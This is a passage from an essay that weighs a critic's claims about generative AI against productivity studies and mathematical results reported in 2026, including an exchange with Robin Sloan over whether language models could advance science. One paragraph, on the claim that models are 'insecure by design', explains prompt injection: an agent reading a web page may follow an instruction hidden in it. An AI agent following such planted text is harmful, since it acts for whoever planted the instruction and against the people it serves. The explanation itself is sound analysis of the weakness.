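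*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found the same narrowing among more than 100,000 developers. Those using the most autonomous agents saved 180% more changes to their code, but MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that this came to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

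Both studies support Bjarnason's claim that individuals cannot discover a tool's effect on an organisation through their own use of it. A programmer can correctly notice that they are writing a third more code and still miss the queue it creates for reviewers. But the studies also count against the homeopathy comparison, because a placebo would be unlikely to raise releases by 30%. Some of the gain may reflect who adopts the tools and when, since neither study randomised who got them.

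Randomised evidence from 2026 is scarcer. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 developers carried out a learning task with or without AI. Those with AI were not significantly faster and scored 17% lower on a later test without it. This is the kind of hidden harm Bjarnason warns about, since a person can finish the task without noticing how little they learned. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports more favourable results from a controlled experiment with 151 professionals, in which AI cut the median completion time by 30.7%. When other developers then extended the code without AI, it made no significant difference whether AI had helped write it.

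A study from outside software shows why controls matter. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that researchers who had chosen to adopt coding agents produced more work than those who had not. Anthropic also gave its agent, Claude Code, to 400 randomly chosen researchers who had not yet adopted one. Over six months, they started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers. Six months is a short time to produce a paper, but the difference between the two comparisons suggests that productive researchers adopt agents sooner.

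### What could change his mind?

Bjarnason tells developers to wait for impartial research and also to assume that the bubble has tainted every study. Taken literally, this means no study published before the bubble bursts could count in favour of the tools, while one that found harm would confirm what he already thought. He also gives his own verdict without waiting. As the commenter supern0va noted, he was already selling a book subtitled *Why generative models are bad for business*.

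The best reply on Bjarnason's behalf is that financial and career incentives bias research towards flattering results, so a reader can discount those and give more weight to results that embarrass whoever paid for them. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three trials with 4,867 developers and finds 26% more completed tasks. By that rule it needs some discounting, because the companies ran the trials themselves and one of them, Microsoft, sells such tools. Anthropic's failure to find any extra papers deserves more weight. This is a sensible way to read the research, but it is not what Bjarnason wrote, and the Anthropic example also counts against him, because the company would hardly have published that study if the bubble distorted every study as badly as he suggests.

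The rule also applies to anyone who cites the slowdown METR found in 2025. They can't dismiss the speedup it found later by saying METR is inside the AI bubble, because both results came from METR. The fair objection to the later result is METR's own, that some tasks and developers were missing.

In medicine, which Bjarnason takes as his model, drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products, and regulators limit the bias by requiring control groups and outcomes fixed in advance. Software researchers are starting to take similar precautions. Bennett (2026), in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, registered the hypotheses and main outcome of a randomised trial of AI access. The trial also tests how the models do on every task with no human involved. A more demanding trial would randomise whole teams, get its funding from outside the industry, and measure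 how much working software each team had a year later and what it cost to maintain. If such a trial found a large gain, Bjarnason's first two points would no longer be a reason to hold off using AI tools.

Bjarnason might well hold off anyway. In the follow-up, he also objects to the effects of generative models on education, healthcare, entry-level jobs and the energy transition. In May 2026 he wrote that the benefits users think they get, which he put at a 5–10% boost, "would be minor even if they were true". A much larger gain would contradict that estimate, but a productivity trial can't determine how much harm to schools faster programming would justify.

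## Did he underestimate the models, and how have his claims aged?

A productivity trial measures what the models do for programmers now. In February 2025, Bjarnason made a much broader claim about what the models could ever do, in an exchange of blog posts with the novelist Robin Sloan.

### The exchange with Sloan

In *Is it okay?*, published on 11 February, Sloan (2025) asked whether it is okay for companies to build language models out of "Everything", his name for nearly all the writing on the internet plus some pirated material. He guessed that this writing supplies close to 90% of a model's value. He thought it is not okay if companies mainly use the models to crowd out human writers and artists. But he thought the models might instead become general-purpose reasoners that help science and medicine. If some later version, "say, Claude 13", could help cure a host of diseases, then "it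 is okay, all of it". He could not imagine putting the state of the media ahead of ridding the world of most cancers.

Sloan saw that the promise of super-science was convenient for the companies, which could repeat it every year while they filled the internet with garbage. He put the chance of super-science between 10% and 50%. His main doubt was the friction of the physical world, which language models had so far avoided. He expected things to be clearer in a few years.

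In *Knowledge tech that's subtly wrong is more dangerous*, Bjarnason rejected nearly every step. He wrote that a model of a data set is not the data set, and that the web is a "poisoned well" that represents human writing badly. In his view, models trained on it make errors at a base rate that no vendor has managed to remove, and in a style that readers associate with correctness. He thought these errors too subtle for any program to detect. He also dismissed super-science as science fiction, writing that "There is no path from language modelling to super-science." He argued that statistical modelling helps biologists or physicists by modelling their measurements, while a language model only models texts, which are themselves an inaccurate model of reality.

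The inaccuracy of text isn't enough to support that conclusion. Human scientists also learn most of what they know from books and papers, many of them wrong in places, and science still works because people check one another's results. So the conclusion depends heavily on Bjarnason's other premise, that nobody can catch a language model's errors automatically.

The next day Sloan (2025), in *Science fiction*, agreed with the label, but pointed out that software that could correspond fluently had been science fiction three years earlier. He wrote that nobody, including the developers, had predicted how readily the models would turn into reasoners, so he did not think anyone could rule out a path with "airless certainty". He would reconsider if Claude's successors made no meaningful contribution to science within a few years, and he wondered whether any evidence might make Bjarnason reconsider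 too.

In *Now I'm disappointed*, Bjarnason answered that it was "absolutely possible" to be certain. His best argument was that anyone who predicted a fluent chatbot in 2019 was extrapolating from years of published progress in language models, whereas no research suggested that an AI scientist was coming. He thought it more plausible that Tesla would build a cold fusion reactor before 2030. He called waiting a few years to find out "deeply unserious", because the companies would spend those years attacking labour, universities and the media. He demanded "extraordinary evidence" but named no result that would change his mind.

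### The results of 2026

Sloan did not have to wait long. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how closely the number of primes up to a given size follows a smooth estimate. It was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

Alpöge says he started from two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting and steered Claude towards the corresponding situation in the full problem. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Parts of the argument use mathematics in which he has little expertise, and he released the argument before he had mastered it.

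The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Verification took about a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people compiled the code. The communities used two independent tools to confirm that the code proved the hypothesis and not an easier statement that resembled it. They then ran an exported copy through several proof checkers written in different programming languages.

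Proof checkers provide the kind of automatic detection that Bjarnason thought impossible. Claude may have made many mistakes while writing the proof, and it learned mathematics from the same flawed training text as everything else. But the checkers reject false steps, however authoritative they sound, so the flaws in that text don't carry over into the finished proof.

A month earlier, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) had presented faster algorithms for two basic problems in computer science. The first, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For a list of n numbers, the number of steps grows as n² with the textbook method and as n^1.9992 with the new one. With a million numbers, the change in the exponent alone saves about 1% of the steps, too little to notice in practice. The second is to find the shortest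 route between every pair of points in a network, where the exponent falls from 3 to 2.9995.

The result matters because computer scientists had assumed that no such improvement was possible. They had linked many other problems to these two and used the links to explain why those problems were also hard to improve on. Because of the same links, the new method now applies to many of them. Claude discovered the algorithm by taking a matrix multiplication method from 1982 and removing every operation not needed for the few entries that matter. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other methods, without success. They then simplified and strengthened Claude's algorithm, and Claude checked the main results in Lean.

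They write that the two hypotheses they refuted "were made to be tested." Anyone could have said beforehand that one sufficiently fast algorithm would overturn them. Bjarnason was just as confident, but he never told Sloan what would overturn his own claims.

On 18 October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, Christopher Sogg's 1991 proposal that waves cannot stay extremely concentrated for long. People had settled the two-dimensional case in 2019, according to InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The new proof covers every dimension and also settles two other well-known conjectures, and a Lean version was ready the next day. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced the proof along with results in complexity theory and quantum physics. The company calls the manuscripts "raw research data"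 and asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

Bjarnason's "no path" claim has failed for mathematics and theoretical computer science. It fails even though people did some of the work, because when Sloan wrote about super-scientists or "super scientist-enablers", Bjarnason replied that neither existed anywhere and that no research suggested either was possible. Claude was at least an enabler for Alpöge, and it made the central discovery in the shortest-paths work.

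Cures for most cancers, Sloan's example, have not arrived, probably for a reason close to the one Sloan gave. No equivalent of Lean can certify a drug, so somebody has to give it to patients and wait. Of the autumn's results, the closest to the physical world is in theoretical physics. In OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*, the physicist Nathaniel Craig describes using GPT-6 Astra to work out in detail a candidate definition of the standard theory of particles. In biology, OpenAI introduced a benchmark in November for how well AI agents handle everyday laboratory science, which is still far from curing a disease. Bjarnason's worry about subtle errors still largely applies wherever the only check is a slow experiment.

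Bjarnason could also concede the prediction and keep his moral conclusion. Sloan was prepared to accept great damage to the arts in exchange for cures, and a theorem about prime numbers is a much smaller benefit. One commenter on *Reason*, Jeremy Keith's post siding with Bjarnason, went further and argued that any breakthroughs would benefit only the extremely rich. That isn't true of proofs that anyone can download, but it may well be true of an expensive drug. Sloan had said that super-science ought to belong to everyone.

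### Did he mean only the models of early 2025?

Bjarnason worded the claim in two ways. In one, he said that nothing can turn "the current text synthesis models" into super-scientists. Read narrowly, this is defensible, since the models of February 2025 did not prove the Riemann hypothesis. But it doesn't answer Sloan, who was talking about a Claude many versions later. In the other, Bjarnason ruled out any path from "language modelling" to super-scientists, at any date, and defended this as a certainty.

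Bjarnason knew about the early reasoning models and expected nothing from them. In his second post he dismissed "the pattern-matching pseudo-reasoning of today's LLMs". This weakens a better defence of him, which is that the models changed in kind. An LLM that developers have trained further on problems with checkable answers is no longer just a model of text, so the path may have started from a different kind of model, but it was a kind he had already considered.

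Few people foresaw how quickly AI would then advance in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) dates the turning point to the summer of 2025, several months after the exchange. In February 2026 the First Proof challenge gave AI models ten research-level questions that were unlikely to be in their training data, and the models solved more than half within the week allowed. Forecasters were still too cautious. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noted that a week before the proof forecasters still expected one in 2035.

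Other well-informed people also underestimated the models, but Bjarnason's mistake was to be certain. A forecaster who predicted 2035 was off by nine years, and Sloan thought super-science less likely than not, but both allowed for the possibility. Bjarnason had gone from "no research supports this" to "this cannot happen", which was much harder to defend.

Keith and another blogger, Michelle Barker, made the related argument that people confuse LLMs with the rest of AI. *Reason* quotes Barker as saying that machine learning could well be a useful scientific tool, especially for finding patterns in data sets too large for people to handle, and that "LLMs are not this." Keith thought a duller name, such as "applied statistics", could have prevented the confusion. The distinction is sound, since a model's success at sorting medical scans is very little evidence of what a chatbot can do. It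 was useful in early 2025, when enthusiasts often credited chatbots with the achievements of quite different systems.

It cannot account for the proofs, though. In *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, a report on the Riemann proof, the mathematics writer Yates (2026) calls Claude a large language model. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had settled the unit distance problem, a geometry question about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly the same distance apart. The company says the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at that problem. These systems developed from the chatbots that Barker had set aside.

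### Four other claims

Super-science was Sloan's subject, and Bjarnason wrote about it only in reply. Four other claims are closer to his usual concerns.

| Claim and date | Evidence by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs translate Icelandic less reliably than older systems do (February 2025) | He gave no test scores, and newer models have since appeared | Not established |
| If every programmer uses a coding assistant, the software industry will collapse, unless the tools improve radically (February 2025) | The tools improved greatly and the industry has not collapsed | No sign of it, but he allowed for this |
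| The technology is "insecure by design" (2026) | Planted text can still mislead a model, but models also find and fix security flaws | Reasonable about the models, too broad about their effects |
| The investment bubble will burst (implied in 2025) | Anthropic floated on the stock market in November 2026 | Undecided, and he set no date |

Bjarnason is an Icelander writing about translation in his own language, which gives his judgment some weight. A bilingual reader can easily verify some of the faults he describes, such as making every doctor a man or turning a neutral word for "partner" into "boyfriend" because the speaker is a woman. But ranking LLMs against older systems requires running the same passages through both and using judges who don't know which system produced which translation. Four months later he told programmers not to trust their own impressions of these tools, and that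 advice applies to translation too.

His prediction about software is hard to test because it was conditional. He expected "a cascade of bugs, poor design, and systemic failures" unless the tools improved in some revolutionary way. METR, which had found that AI slowed experienced developers in early 2025, was reporting a material speedup by 2026, and a supporter could say this was the improvement he had allowed for. There are signs of strain, notably in the firms whose reviewers now send more code back, but also signs that AI can make software safer. In November 2026 OpenAI described an automated system that had found 948 flaws in Linux, each of which could let someone with limited access take over a machine, and had written patches for them. People wrote and reviewed most of that code long before coding assistants existed.

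Bjarnason himself changed the baseline in a March 2026 essay, "The two worlds of programming", where he says software has been in a worsening crisis since at least 2007 because monopolies and customer lock-in mean that quality no longer matters commercially. His example is CrowdStrike, the security company whose faulty update caused outages worldwide but whose shares later rose above their earlier peak. If he is right, AI may be making an old decline worse, but it will be hard to say how much of any future failure is due to AI.

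"Insecure by design" is the most defensible of the four. An LLM receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one run of text, so if someone hides an instruction in a web page, an agent that reads the page may follow it. Training a model to resist makes such failures rarer but doesn't rule them out. The weakness comes from how the models work, and Bjarnason is right that a new version does not automatically remove it. But using LLMs doesn't always make software less secure, as the Linux patches show.

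Bjarnason's advice to wait until the AI bubble pops assumes that it will, though he does not seem to have predicted this outright. In *The print edition of The Intelligence Illusion is available for order*, he admits that he had expected a bubble but not one "this big or this irrational". Anthropic's flotation shows that investors were still keen in November 2026, as they would also be near the top of a bubble. Writing about the flotation that week, Sloan (2026) recalled that Amazon went public in 1997, when it was barely a hint of what it would become. Amazon then survived the dot-com crash. A crash in AI shares would vindicate Bjarnason about the investors but leave open whether the technology is any good.

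### His own view of how the work has aged

In the same 2025 post about the print edition, Bjarnason called his writing on generative models "both relevant and accurate" two years on. He was surprised only by the relevance. He said that the flaws were fundamental to the technology, and that the models would have needed something completely new to become productive in business, of a kind American tech companies no longer invent. He also thought that poor productivity should not decide the matter, given the environmental damage and the political uses of the models.

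Bjarnason's description of the models' flaws has held up better than his explanation. Models still fabricate information and give different answers to the same request. But American companies did produce coding agents and reasoning models, whether or not these count as completely new, and the increase in software releases described earlier would be hard to explain if the tools didn't work.

Bjarnason makes the same case more briefly in the post with the lead-paint comparison, his answer to the reader who asked whether he had hardened. He wrote that details vary from version to version while the "fundamental issues remain roughly the same", and speech transcription was still his one clear exception. A republished copy is dated 28 May 2026, but his own feed shows the original was out by 9 February. That was before the year's largest results in mathematics, so it would be unfair to read the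 post as a response to them.

"The two worlds of programming" followed in March and comes closest to answering Sloan's question about evidence. In it, Bjarnason grants that developers who feel more productive "are right", in the sense that LLMs make it easier to do work that doesn't matter. He says believers and critics see the same behaviour in the tools but judge it by what they already thought of the software industry, so nothing either group can say will persuade the other. He is writing about code, not science, but no result could settle a disagreement of that kind.

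Donald Knuth, one of the founders of the academic study of algorithms, reacted differently that month after Claude solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks. In a note quoted by Willison (2026), he called the result a joy and conceded that he would have to rethink his view of generative AI at some point.

Bjarnason's last known statement on LLMs is an essay of 14 May 2026 that compares them to leaded petrol. Asking whether they work for business, he answers "Mostly not." He does revise his view of the software industry, calling his understanding of how it works "historical" because of the war with Iran and the decline of American power, on which he thinks the industry depends. He is not known to have commented on the proofs of October and November.
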